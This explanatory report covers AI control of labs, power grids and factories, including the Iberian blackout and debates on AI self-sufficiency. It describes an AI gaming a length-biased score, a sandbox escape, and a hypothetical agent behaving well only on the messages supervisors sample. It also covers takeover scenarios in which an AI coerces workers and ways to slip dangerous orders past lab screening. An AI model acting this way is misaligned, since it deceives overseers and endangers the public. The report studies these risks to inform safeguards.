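The agent designs molecules, arranges the tests, reads the results and changes its plan for the next round. In a search for molecules that attach to the protein myoglobin, it judged one to be an improvement, but control tests showed that the molecule didn't really recognise the target. The agent then changed its design rules and did better in the next round. According to 张, people still review the sequences, check the procedures and supervise the robot. Google calls the system a research prototype.

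The false lead matters because a closed loop improves whatever it measures. Without the controls, the agent could have spent many rounds perfecting a molecule that didn't work. Google's Co-Scientist, a research system built on its Gemini models, did something similar in a task with no laboratory. While trying to improve an AI program that answers medical questions, it found that very long answers scored well. According to 机器之心's *惊！AI开始亲自动手做实验了* (2026), much of the gain disappeared when the researchers penalised length.

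Co-Scientist has also run physical equipment, and in this case the AI wrote the machine's instructions itself. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall, 2026) describes a furnace that grows crystals from hot gases. Published recipes often fail in a different furnace because small changes in shape or airflow alter the result, and researchers can spend months adjusting a recipe. The team gave Gemini 3 Deep Think a description of their home-built furnace and available chemicals. Within minutes, it worked out a recipe and translated it into code that controlled the furnace.

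It grew single-layer crystals of three semiconductors, each on the first attempt, including two that the team had never grown in that furnace. 机器之心 reports that at least five repeat runs confirmed the results and that the whole process took about an hour.

A harder project on the same kind of equipment went less smoothly. Co-Scientist proposed 272 ways to make another thin material more safely than usual. Researchers chose among the best and worked through 25 rounds of experiments before they made something that closely resembled the target, though they haven't confirmed its atomic structure. At first they could repeat the result only 11.5% of the time. The main cause of the failures was oxygen leaking in past worn seals. After people cleaned the tubes, replaced the seals and improved maintenance, the success rate rose to 68%.

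The longest unattended runs have come from experiments that don't require handling liquids or moving samples. *Autonomous Quantum Transport Measurements of 2D Semiconductors by an AI Agent* (Bauer, Whalen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was given brief instructions for measuring tiny electronic devices at very low temperatures. The agent planned the measurements, operated the instruments, analysed the data and wrote a report, in campaigns lasting up to six days. Once a sample is cold and wired up, this kind of experiment consists almost entirely of changing voltages, magnetic fields and temperatures, which software can do.

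So there is no single ranking of these systems from least to most autonomous. VERID's agent changes its own plan, but people supervise the robot. Gemini wrote the furnace's code, but people still had to look after the seals. GPT-5 worked on a much larger scale than either but had the least freedom in controlling the machines.

### One connector for many machines

Connecting AI to a laboratory used to be slow because each machine came with its own software. In August 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of laboratories and manufacturers an early version of a specification meant to solve this problem. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* estimates, based on its partners' early projects, that the specification cuts the work from weeks or months to hours or minutes.

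Each device gets a driver, a program that translates between the device and the computer. The driver accepts simple commands such as "get temperature" or "set temperature". Users can add facts that the device's software lacks, such as the weight of a robot arm. The driver uses this information to write a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce. With this file, an agent can operate a machine it has never encountered.

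The standard works with any device that has a programmable interface. Early users have connected liquid handlers, robot arms, plate readers, microscopes and the lasers in a quantum computer to it. At Carnegie Mellon University, an agent ran equipment spread across three incompatible computers and completed a type of drug-testing experiment about three times faster than before. TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* reports that a scientist at the drug company Genentech sent Claude a PDF of an experiment, and Claude carried it out on the equipment by itself.

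Anthropic's description includes enforced limits but no required *approval step*, a point where a machine must wait for an authorised person to agree before it acts. Laboratories can add one, but they would need to decide what counts as a single action, because agents can bundle many commands together. In one test, Claude learned to align a laser by adjusting it and checking the result with a camera. It then wrote a script that did the whole job as one command, so anyone approving that command would be approving every movement in it.

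eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026) points out that the announcement also gives no details about how to verify an agent's identity, restrict its permissions or record its commands. These gaps may be reasonable in an early preview for chosen partners. They would matter much more once Anthropic published the standard for anyone to use, which it plans to do.

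A driver's limits are software, so unlike an interlock, they hold only if the agent can't change or bypass them. TNW mentions an earlier report that another Anthropic product, Claude Cowork, could escape its sealed-off environment and read login details on a Mac.

From 20 January 2027, the EU's new Machinery Regulation will cover safety functions based on AI. TNW argues that a file limiting a robot arm's speed and angles performs such a function, so whoever writes it may have produced a regulated component. For high-risk categories, a manufacturer's own declaration that the product is safe would no longer be enough.

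Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard* that the standard also works with models from other companies and with open-source ones. This helps scientists avoid depending on one supplier. But an open model may run on the laboratory's own computer, so a developer can't always stop the machines by refusing the laboratory's requests.

### How a cloud laboratory takes an order

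Cloud laboratories differ in their details, but an order usually goes through these stages:

1. The customer opens an account, and the provider checks who they are.
2. The customer picks an existing procedure and fills in the settings, or pays the provider's staff to develop a new one.
3. The customer chooses materials from the laboratory's stock or posts samples to it.
4. Software checks that the machines can carry out the order and finds a time for it.
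5. Staff load the materials, and the robots run the procedure.
6. The customer receives the data. Staff throw the materials away or ship them to the customer.

Several of these stages could stop a dangerous order, but each checks something different. Stage 1 checks the customer's identity, so an AI agent using a respected university's account would pass, whether the university had given it access or it had stolen the password. The software at stage 4 usually checks whether the order will run, as the Ginkgo schema did.

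Staff are most likely to notice a problem when a customer requests a new procedure, because they have to understand it well enough to automate it. Someone loading a tray of coded tubes for one of many customers has little information that would reveal one. Shipping is another useful point to check. If a laboratory sends out only data and destroys everything else, a dishonest customer gets no physical product, though what they learn can also be dangerous.

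Companies that make DNA to order have a more developed screening system. An order for DNA is a definite string of letters, which software can compare with the sequences of dangerous organisms and toxins. Staff then review close matches and ask the customer about them. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported that AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins could get past the screening software, though an update closed most of the gap.

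A whole procedure is much harder to screen than a genetic sequence. "Mix these two liquids, keep them warm overnight and measure the glow" could describe thousands of harmless experiments, and the instructions would look the same if one of the liquids were dangerous. The risk depends on what is in the tubes, what the steps do in combination and what the customer plans to do next. A database of dangerous procedures could not work like a database of sequences, because exact matching would miss a procedure if its wording or order changed slightly, and looser matching would flag a lot of ordinary biology.

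A customer can also divide the work between laboratories so that none of them sees the whole. The same problem arises when two harmless answers become harmful in combination. The laboratories could compare records, but customers pay them partly to keep research confidential.

Providers can make the job easier. Ginkgo's software recorded the contents and concentration of every ingredient GPT-5 could choose, because the laboratory had supplied them all. A provider that used only its own stock, or tested what customers sent in, would know far more about the materials in an experiment than one that ran "sample 14" without checking it. Customers would lose some flexibility, and many use a laboratory to study materials that nobody else has.

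American policy has concentrated on DNA. A 2024 federal framework asked researchers with government funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from suppliers that screen their orders. An executive order in May 2025 directed officials to revise or replace the framework. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 repeated the funding condition and called for DNA companies to share data about suspicious customers. These measures apply to purchases of DNA and the machines that make it, so they don't cover a cloud laboratory that only mixes, heats and measures what its customers send.

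For loss of control, the identity check is probably the most important of these barriers in the short term. An AI system acting without permission would need an account, a way to pay and a believable reason for its order. In February 2026, models couldn't reliably pass identity checks. But a laboratory that relied only on these checks would still be vulnerable to agents that break in, as in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident.

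### Is hands-on skill the bottleneck?

Some biologists think that AI adds little danger because the hard part of laboratory work is learning what written methods leave out, such as what healthy cells look like or when to abandon a batch and start again. People learn this *tacit knowledge* by practising next to someone who already has it. If it is the main obstacle, a beginner with excellent advice will still fail in the laboratory.

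In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether AI models help beginners do laboratory biology. Between June and August 2025, 153 beginners attempted a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory. They were randomly assigned to have either access to AI models or only the internet. Of the people with AI, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference easily explained by chance.

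This is good evidence that the models of the time didn't turn beginners into competent biologists, but much weaker evidence against smaller effects. Only nine people across both groups completed the core set. Even if AI had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have had only about a one in four chance of detecting it.

AI may have helped somewhat on individual tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five, and its largest lead was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range is from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

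The models are also well over a year old, and stronger ones might give better advice. A more basic limitation is that the trial was about people using their own hands, which customers of an automated laboratory don't have to do. Ginkgo's staff put their skill into a set of procedures once, and GPT-5 then used those procedures hundreds of times without having the skill itself. The Model Hardware Standard similarly records facts that were previously in paper manuals or in an experienced technician's head.

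Automation therefore moves the need for skill from the person who wants the experiment to the person who sets up the machines. Repeating an established procedure takes very little skill, but doing something that nobody has automated still takes a lot, and the people who provide that skill are well placed to ask what the work is for. The Gemini furnace slightly weakens the claim that new work needs skilled people, because the model worked out how to grow two materials that were new to that furnace, though it used equipment that skilled people had built.

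AI can also guide a person through laboratory work. Researchers have built systems in which a scientist wears smart glasses and an AI agent watches through them, gives the next instruction and points out mistakes. This is much better guidance than a chatbot could give the beginners in the trial. It is not known whether such guidance would have changed the trial's result, since the trial tested only text advice.

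### Faults that need hands

Automated laboratories still break down in ordinary ways. The trade publication R&D World describes AutoLabs, a system in which AI agents write instructions for a robot that prepares chemicals, then check those instructions before sending them. The robot accepted the instructions for four of the five test experiments every time, and for the fifth with occasional problems, but it fully carried out only two of the five.

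Cheap liquid handlers often lack sensors to detect when they have drawn up a bubble or failed to pick up a tip. The run continues, and the mistake shows up hours later as a strange result, if anyone notices it. A model that receives only the data may then wrongly attribute the result to the chemistry. Anthropic reports the opposite error at Genentech, where Claude treated failures caused by foam in protein samples as software bugs until researchers guided it to the physical cause.

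Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, describes laboratories that run around the clock on work from battery chemistry to cancer therapies, and where students can fix some faults remotely. AI agents are likely to take over much of this troubleshooting. An agent at the quantum computing company QuEra has already built a controller that restores a laser to its exact frequency without help 99.3% of the time.

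Replacing a cracked tube or a leaking seal is hard to automate. The part may be at the back of a machine designed for human fingers, and the repairer often has to find the fault by touch or by trial and error. Humanoid robots might one day do this work, but they would need much better hands. The machines in a cloud laboratory can't maintain one another, because each can do only its own job.

Automated laboratories also use up supplies quickly. Every test plate in the GPT-5 experiment needed a second plate to hold its ingredients, so the 480 designs used at least 960 plates. People loaded and removed these, along with pipette tips, chemicals and frozen lysate. An AI system that took over such a laboratory could do harm with whatever was already inside, possibly before anyone noticed, but it couldn't keep the laboratory running for long if the staff refused to restock it.

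## Power grids and the speed of automatic control

A laboratory experiment usually takes hours to go wrong, which gives staff a chance to notice, but a power grid can collapse in less than half a minute. Engineers automated the grid's fastest decisions decades ago, so in many places connecting AI would replace a simple automatic device with a much more complicated one, rather than remove a human step.

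Grids depend on *operational technology*, the computers and networks that run physical equipment in power stations, grids, water works and factories.

### How a grid keeps its balance

Grids store very little electricity, so power stations must produce almost exactly what customers are using at every moment. The frequency of the current shows whether they are keeping up. In Europe, alternating current normally completes 50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz. If a power station fails, the heavy spinning generators elsewhere cover the shortfall from their own motion for a few seconds. This slows them down, and the frequency drops. At first it falls by

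f₀ΔP / (2HS)

hertz per second, where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP the missing power, S the total capacity of the spinning generators, and H the number of seconds for which they could supply full power from their motion alone.

Suppose an isolated 50-hertz grid has 50 gigawatts (GW) of generators and an inertia constant (H) of 4 seconds. If it lost 2 GW of generation and nothing responded, the frequency would fall by 0.25 hertz a second. After four seconds it would reach 49 hertz, the point at which automatic equipment in continental Europe starts cutting off customers to save the rest of the grid.

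Several layers of control work to prevent this. The times below are typical, and they vary between countries.

| Layer | Typical time | What happens | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relays | About a tenth of a second | A relay detects a fault and opens a circuit breaker | Choose the settings in advance |
| Frequency response | Seconds, with full effect within about 30 | Power stations and batteries adjust their output to the frequency they measure | Choose the settings in advance |
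| Automatic generation control | New commands every few seconds, full effect in minutes | A central computer adjusts selected power stations | Watch, and switch it off if necessary |
| Dispatch | Every 5 to 15 minutes | Software works out the cheapest safe way to meet demand | Review or override the results, though some instructions go out automatically |
| Day-ahead scheduling | The day before | Software matches offers to sell power with expected demand | Make the offers and check that the plan is safe |

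The two fastest layers work locally, without instructions from the control room. A relay compares a measurement such as current or voltage with a fixed limit. For frequency response, many power stations follow a rule called *droop*, which ties their output to the grid's frequency. With a common setting of 5%, a drop of 0.1 hertz makes a 500-megawatt (MW) station add 20 MW.

Frequency response stops a fall in grid frequency but leaves it slightly too low. Automatic generation control then brings the frequency back to normal and restores the planned power flows to neighbouring grids.

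Nobody approves individual actions in the three fastest layers, so they are an old example of pre-authorised limits. This arrangement has worked well partly because the devices are simple enough for engineers to predict what each will do.

### Where grid operators use AI

Grid operators use AI mostly for forecasts and advice, in the slower layers where people still have a role.

Britain's National Energy System Operator gets a solar forecast from Open Climate Fix, a non-profit. A machine-learning model uses satellite images of clouds to predict how much solar power the country will produce over the next few hours. The control room uses the forecast to decide how much other generation to keep ready.

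In 2025, California's grid operator, CAISO, announced a pilot of Genie, a generative AI program that reads equipment outage reports and summarises them for engineers. Its role is advisory, because a person still decides what to do about an outage.

Direct control by a trained model is much rarer on large grids, judging by what operators have made public. The French operator RTE has installed automatic controllers that can turn down wind farms when local power lines are close to overloading. They calculate the best action from a mathematical model of the local network, so whether they count as AI depends on the definition. In China, a State Grid company in Jiangsu province installed a prototype around 2020 that had learned to adjust voltages by trial and error. It exchanged data with the control centre's software every five minutes, but its published results came from tests on recorded snapshots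 of the grid.

Small trained models also run on the equipment itself. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, describes controllers that use such models to spot anomalies or balance loads. Language models usually run on a company's business network, where they may work on data exported from the equipment.

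A forecast can still do harm if operators rely on it. Shortly before the Iberian blackout of April 2025, solar panels in Spain and Portugal were producing 20.1 GW, and the grid had enough reserve to cover a sudden loss of 2 GW, according to EPRI (2025), an American electricity research institute. A 10% error in a solar forecast would have been as large as that reserve. But forecast errors usually develop over minutes or hours, which gives operators time to start other power stations.

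### From advice to control in Google's data centres

The best-known case of an AI system moving from advice to direct control is the cooling of Google's data centres. In 2016 Google's AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment and cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. Staff had to check the recommendations and enter them by hand, which they told the developers took too much effort.

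In August 2018 Google announced that a new version was controlling the equipment itself:

1. Every five minutes, the system takes readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use.
3. The system discards any action it is unsure about, and any that would break safety limits written by the data centre's operators.
4. It sends the best remaining action to the local control system, which checks it against its own limits before carrying it out.
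5. Operators can end AI control at any time, and ordinary rule-based control then takes over.

Energy savings over the older method grew from 12% to around 30% in the first nine months. Google could probably have saved more with looser limits, but it chose to give up some efficiency for safety.

In 2022 DeepMind and the cooling company Trane reported tests of a similar system in two other buildings, where it cut energy use by about 9% and 13%. Former members of the Google project founded Phaidra, which sells AI control for industrial cooling.

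Google's design limits the AI's permissions at two separate points and keeps the ordinary controls ready to take over. It also depends on water and air taking minutes to warm up, which gives those controls time to act before anything overheats. Dispatch runs at about the same pace and would be the easiest part of a grid to run this way. Frequency response would be much harder, because it is over before the Google system would have taken its next reading.

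Google made the change because staff were tired of typing in settings they nearly always accepted, and it did not have to decide that human judgement was worthless. Grid operators who receive good advice from an AI every few minutes will probably get tired of entering it by hand too.

### How Spain and Portugal lost power

On 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity. It was Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years, and a panel of 49 experts spent ten months investigating it. AI was not among the causes they found, but the blackout shows how quickly ordinary automatic equipment can bring down a grid.

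The underlying problem was high voltage, which operators control separately from frequency. Voltage depends largely on *reactive power*, which flows back and forth in a grid without doing useful work. Lightly loaded power lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Generators and large coils called *shunt reactors* can absorb it.

The trouble built up slowly. Voltages in Spain became more variable from around 09:00 and began to swing significantly after 10:30, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. Around noon, power also started to oscillate across the European grid. S&P Global reports that operators damped the oscillations by reducing the flow between Spain and France, connecting more lines in southern Spain and switching a direct-current link with France to a fixed flow. But these measures also left lines carrying less power, which raised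 the voltage.

The cascade then began. The event times below come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, except for the last, which comes from an earlier official report quoted by the trade outlet Enlit.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Wind and solar plants producing 355 MW disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants producing 727 MW disconnect in Badajoz |
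| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants producing 928 MW disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |
| 12:33:23 | The direct-current link to France disconnects, and the system collapses |

The sequence took 26 seconds, and five seconds passed between the disconnection in Badajoz and the loss of the lines to France and Morocco. Digital Substation, another trade outlet, puts the cascade at about 90 seconds, probably because it starts counting earlier. It reports that Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal 5,900 MW, and that restoring power took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

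When generators that had been absorbing reactive power disconnected, the loss of that absorption pushed the voltage up further and caused more generators to disconnect. Many wind and solar plants couldn't counter the rise because their controllers kept reactive power in a fixed ratio to output, regardless of voltage. Some conventional power stations also absorbed less reactive power than the rules required.

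The three large disconnections came to about 2,010 MW, roughly what the reserves could cover. But the reserves were meant to replace missing power, and the immediate problem was high voltage. The automatic emergency plan cut off customers, which helps when power is short but tends to raise the voltage. The direct-current link was still sending power out of Spain during the collapse because operators had earlier set it to a constant flow to stop the oscillations.

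Manual control also failed. ENTSO-E found that only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some reactors when voltage was low during the oscillations. They had to reconnect them manually and did not have enough time.

Requiring a person to approve every important action would not have helped here, because a person was already responsible for the reactors. The panel recommends better automatic voltage control and an emergency plan that can handle fast voltage changes. None of the recommended solutions needs a general-purpose AI system, and ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* says operators could install them with existing technology.

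### What a general AI system would change

A relay has a few inputs, a limit and one action, so engineers can test it thoroughly. A general-purpose AI system could read manuals and weather reports, combine hundreds of measurements and choose among thousands of actions. This flexibility could help in an emergency that nobody had planned for. In Spain, a capable system might have noticed unusual voltage changes by 11:00 and warned the control room an hour and a half before the collapse.

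But engineers couldn't list everything such a system might do. CISA notes that language models usually include some randomness, so the same input can produce different outputs. Engineers would treat that behavior as a defect in a relay.

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on advanced AI in critical infrastructure. One problem it identifies is the *speed-oversight gap*, in which an AI acts faster than people can check or stop it. It proposes judging safeguards by the total time from the start of unsafe behaviour to its containment. This includes the time needed to detect the problem, confirm the alarm, understand it, pass it to the right person, get a decision, act, and check that the action worked. If each of these seven steps took four seconds, the total would be 28 seconds, longer than the entire Iberian cascade.

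A system that only gives advice could also cause trouble. Thapa and colleagues imagine a grid company that uses an AI assistant to plan maintenance and respond to incidents. An attacker corrupts a document the assistant relies on, so the assistant recommends a dangerous but plausible switching operation. The operator, short of time and facing too many alarms, accepts the recommendation. Other software then reuses the same false information, which makes the mistake harder to find. A misaligned assistant could give the same advice without an attack.

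Grid companies that all bought the same AI system would also share its faults, as robots running one model do.

There is little direct evidence that failures of AI systems would spread between grids and other infrastructure. Of the 226 sources Thapa and colleagues kept after screening, 157 dealt with new capabilities for attack and defence, but only 23 with failures spreading between systems. They acknowledge that such failures are hard to observe and confirm. The Iberian blackout shows that a local fault can spread very quickly, but not whether AI would make this more common.

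### How people lose control of a working system

Loss of control can also develop slowly, while everything appears to work. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, studied this with a method from safety engineering. The method treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits, which can happen even when every part works as its designers intended. An action by the person or device in control can be unsafe in four ways:

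- they don't take it when it is needed
- they take it when it isn't needed
- they take it too early, too late or in the wrong order
- they continue it for too long or stop too soon.

Switching on Spain's reactors too late is an example of bad timing in a system without AI. Barrett and colleagues expect timing to be especially difficult when people supervise AI, because it acts faster than they do. Supervisors who can't react in time have to predict what the AI will do, and they may predict badly.

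People who depend on an AI system can also become unwilling to switch it off, and safeguards tend to weaken when nothing goes wrong. After five years without an incident, a company may cancel its emergency drills or fail to notice that the system no longer works the way its staff think it does.

Barrett and colleagues apply the method to a hypothetical intelligence agency whose AI agent reads suspects' messages and flags possible bomb plots. Human supervisors check samples of the flagged and unflagged messages. In one scenario, the agent works out which messages the supervisors will sample and behaves well only on those. The supervisors conclude it is reliable, and a real plot goes undetected. In another scenario, the agent has found better warning signs than the words it was told to look for. The supervisors see that it is ignoring their instructions and correct it, which makes the system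 less safe.

Both problems could arise in a control room. Suppose an AI dispatcher changed the output of power stations every five minutes, and engineers reviewed one decision in fifty. A dispatcher that could predict the reviews could pass every one while running the grid with too little reserve the rest of the time. And an engineer who overruled a strange-looking instruction might cause an overload that the instruction would have prevented.

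The study describes scenarios and does not estimate how likely they are. It covers people supervising a process that contains AI and excludes systems in which an AI is itself the controller. It is therefore more relevant to how the control room supervises an AI dispatcher than to how the dispatcher controls the grid.

### What governments advise

In December 2025, CISA and its partners published guidance backed by agencies from seven countries. They advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. They also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

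Several of its recommendations concern how to connect an AI system:

- Send data out of the equipment's network to the AI, without giving the AI a permanent way in.
- Set safe limits on what equipment may do, and record the AI's decisions separately from those of people and other machines.
- Make sure that ordinary automation or manual control can take over if the AI fails.
- Have staff practise manual skills and check AI outputs against other evidence, including their own senses.
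- Ask suppliers to reveal any AI inside their products, and to let operators turn it off.

The guidance is voluntary. By its own account, most international technical standards for AI fit office computing better than physical equipment, so a company that wants to follow the guidance has to work out many of the details alone.

On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026) announced broader guidance on AI agents, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, written with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. It warns that agents can gain permissions nobody meant to give them, behave in unexpected ways and make it unclear who is responsible. According to NSA (2026), it covers critical infrastructure, including defence. It isn't specifically about physical equipment, so it complements the December guidance rather than replacing it.

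In October 2026, after the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, American agencies added ten practices for dealing with rogue AI agents, from preparation to recovery and reporting. These practices are also voluntary (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*).

### Would existing safeguards contain a misbehaving AI?

Grid engineers reasonably answer worries about AI by pointing to existing safeguards. Control rooms can return to manual operation, the networks that run equipment are separate from the internet, and local protection works without instructions from a central computer. An AI that issued a dangerous command would face these obstacles and couldn't overcome them by persuasion.

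In December 2015 attackers took over computers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and opened circuit breakers remotely, cutting off about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and power returned within about six hours. People regained physical control even though they had temporarily lost control of the computers, but some of the control equipment was still not working properly two months later.

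Manual operation is hard to keep up for long. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. The figure was relayed by an industry coalition that campaigns for more spending on security. It also excludes companies that could keep most, but not all, of their customers supplied. The Ukrainian and Iberian outages both ended well within 48 hours, so neither tested this limit. Grid operators could have to work manually for weeks if people didn't trust an AI system enough to switch it back on.

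In the fastest layers of grid control, people can't take over from an AI controller because they can't adjust a power station several times a second. The realistic fallback is the simpler automatic controller that the AI replaced. This works only if the company keeps the old controller connected, maintained and tested instead of removing it to save money.

Separate networks are a strong protection where they exist. In 2026 attackers hit hundreds of water systems in at least 12 American states. Greig (2026) reports in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* that many of the affected devices should never have been online. Some had default passwords or none and shared a network with unrelated computers. Large American grid companies must meet security standards, so they are probably better protected than a small town's waterworks.

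Attackers also use AI to find such gaps. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert dated 30 November, describes numerous incidents in which intruders used AI agents against American organisations, including some that run critical infrastructure. The agents relied on familiar weaknesses but worked faster and on more targets. The alert doesn't indicate that any agent reached physical equipment. These were cases of misuse, because people directed the attacks, but an AI acting on its own could use the same weaknesses.

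Separating the equipment's network also conflicts with direct control by AI. If data can only leave that network, an AI can forecast demand or advise the control room, but it can't operate a switch. A company that wants AI to control equipment has to let commands into the network, which gives up part of the protection. This is a good reason to treat the move from advice to control as a much bigger step than it may seem to staff who are tired of entering commands by hand.

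Local protection is the most reliable of these safeguards against damage to individual machines. If an AI sent too much power down a line, a relay would disconnect the line regardless of the AI's instructions. But a grid can collapse even while relays protect its equipment. In Spain, generators disconnected to protect themselves from high voltage, and each disconnection raised the voltage for the others. ENTSO-E also found that many protection settings broke the rules or didn't suit the wider grid. An AI could cause a similar cascade without exceeding any limit, by leaving the grid with so little margin that one ordinary fault would start the cascade.

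A misbehaving AI with broad control of a grid could probably cause a blackout, but existing safeguards would make it much harder for the AI to stop people from restoring power. A blackout would cut off electricity to any data centre on that grid, so an AI that depended on one would harm itself once the backup generators ran out of fuel.

Recovery would be much slower if the AI damaged equipment, because a large transformer can take two years or more to replace. It would also be harder if the AI could change relay settings, disable the ordinary controllers or interfere with the restart, when operators have to reconnect power stations and customers a few at a time. The AI needs none of these permissions to choose which power stations run in the next five minutes. A grid company could let AI handle dispatch and still keep the relays, backup controllers and restart procedure on equipment that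 the AI cannot reach.

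## Factories, and machines that build machines

Data centres depend on factories for chips, pumps, fans and replacement transformers, and people still do essential work in almost all of those factories. As long as that is true, an AI system that escaped human control would need human help to keep running for long. That would change if factories could run without workers and machines could build more of themselves.

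### Factories that run in the dark

A *dark factory*, also called a lights-out factory, needs so few workers that it could run with the lights off. Such factories are older than modern AI: FANUC, the Japanese robot maker, opened its first fully automated line in 2001. By 2003, robots at one of its factories were building about 50 robots a day, unsupervised for up to a month, according to New Atlas. People there mainly design, program and supervise the system and do preventive maintenance, Industrial Automation India reports.

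Removing the last workers takes a long time, even for a company that makes robots. FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* describes a plant that makes metal cabinets for robot controllers. In 2000 robots took over the cutting, bending, welding and painting, but the plant lost time to short stoppages and inefficient handling of parts. A second building, in 2011, had a better layout and robots with cameras. A third, in 2016, added automatic checks on bends and welds. FANUC began renewing the first building in 2022, replacing troublesome cables with wireless devices and automating the cleaning of the dies that shape the metal. After more than twenty years, FANUC's stated aim was still to run the plant for long hours "with minimal staff".

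Programs written in advance can run a plant like this because each cabinet is much like the last. AI helps when conditions vary. *Inside Xiaomi's near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds* (Huy Duc, 2026) describes a Beijing plant with 11 production lines and tens of thousands of sensors. If the weather makes the glue thicker or thinner, the software recalculates the pump pressure. People still load components into the machines and move finished phones to the packing equipment. Xiaomi's claim of 100% automation covers only the key stages. SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* reports that the company's figure for the whole line is 81%, and that people also supervise and maintain it.

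Two other Chinese plants differ in what they have automated, with one using robots for work on site and the other giving software more of the decisions. People's Daily Online's *「ダークファクトリー」を訪ねて AIが支える中国の24時間連続スマート製造* (2026) describes an ore-processing plant where robots inspect and clean the site while staff control the whole process from a centre 2 kilometres away. At Midea's washing-machine factory in Jingzhou, 14 AI agents handle tasks that include production, energy and maintenance, according to Yicai's *Chinese Home Appliance Giant Midea Receives World's First AI Agent Factory Certification*. Human quality inspectors still work there, wearing glasses through which AI guides them, as Caixin's *Midea Unveils Groundbreaking AI Factory* (2025) reports.

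Fully automated factories are rare, but the research firm GlobalData forecasts that their number will grow from a handful to hundreds by 2030 (Atkinson, 2026). Shifts without workers are already practical for machining and moulding large numbers of similar parts, where machines can set themselves up for the next job, according to Roland Berger's *Building autonomous factories to solve the labor scarcity challenge*. Work with soft materials is much harder to automate. In Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), the robot maker Aitu reports that its machines separate pieces of fabric correctly 97% of the time, but only for one type of fabric and one kind of product. Its general manager says humanoids can't yet run a whole production flow without people. According to Quality Magazine, most manufacturers aren't trying to remove all their workers, because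 they want people to trace the causes of defects and redesign the process.

### What an AI system would lose without people

The research group AI Impacts argues that an AI system that killed everyone today would also destroy itself. Power stations would break down with nobody to repair them. The specialised chips that run AI last about five to seven years, and making new ones takes a long chain of companies whose engineers keep much of their knowledge in their heads. Electricity is the more urgent need, because a system could stockpile enough chips to last for years but would lose power soon after the grid failed.

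This dependence on human labor gives an AI system with long-term goals a reason to keep people alive, and it lets people stop the system by refusing to work. Self-sustaining production would remove both protections, leaving people to rely on force or on whatever controls they had built in.

Both protections have limits. A system that didn't care about its own survival would have no reason to spare the people who maintained it, although AI Impacts points out that it would also have less reason to seek power. A system that needs workers might coerce them instead of cooperating, or try to learn their jobs first. AI Impacts replies that people would notice an AI practising chip manufacture much more easily than they would detect a hidden motive. One reader objected that the argument misses obvious partial solutions because it was made without seriously trying to solve the problem from the AI's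 side. That seems fair, since a small captive workforce would be one such solution.

In Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about the future of AI, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposes a milestone called *self-sufficient AI*. AI systems would reach it if they and their machinery could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human had died. Cotra wrote in early 2026 that this was more likely than not within ten years. She also warned that AI could take over while still depending on people for physical work, so reaching the milestone isn't a requirement for losing control. It is a requirement for an AI system to survive human extinction, which a scientist at the RAND Corporation also stresses in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

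In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about when AI might become self-sufficient. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, puts the chance of it happening within 20 years below 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. Six years after he saw delivery robots working well on a university campus, they still weren't everywhere, although he thinks the hardware needed no major breakthrough.

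Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and she wants researchers to map the whole supply chain and track how that number changes. The number matters because tens of millions of people would be very hard to coerce or bribe, while a few thousand might not be. Lee doubts it could fall that low, because if a mine in Chile needs a person for the last 1% of a job, somebody has to be there, and thousands of other places have similar jobs.

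### Three stages of an industrial explosion

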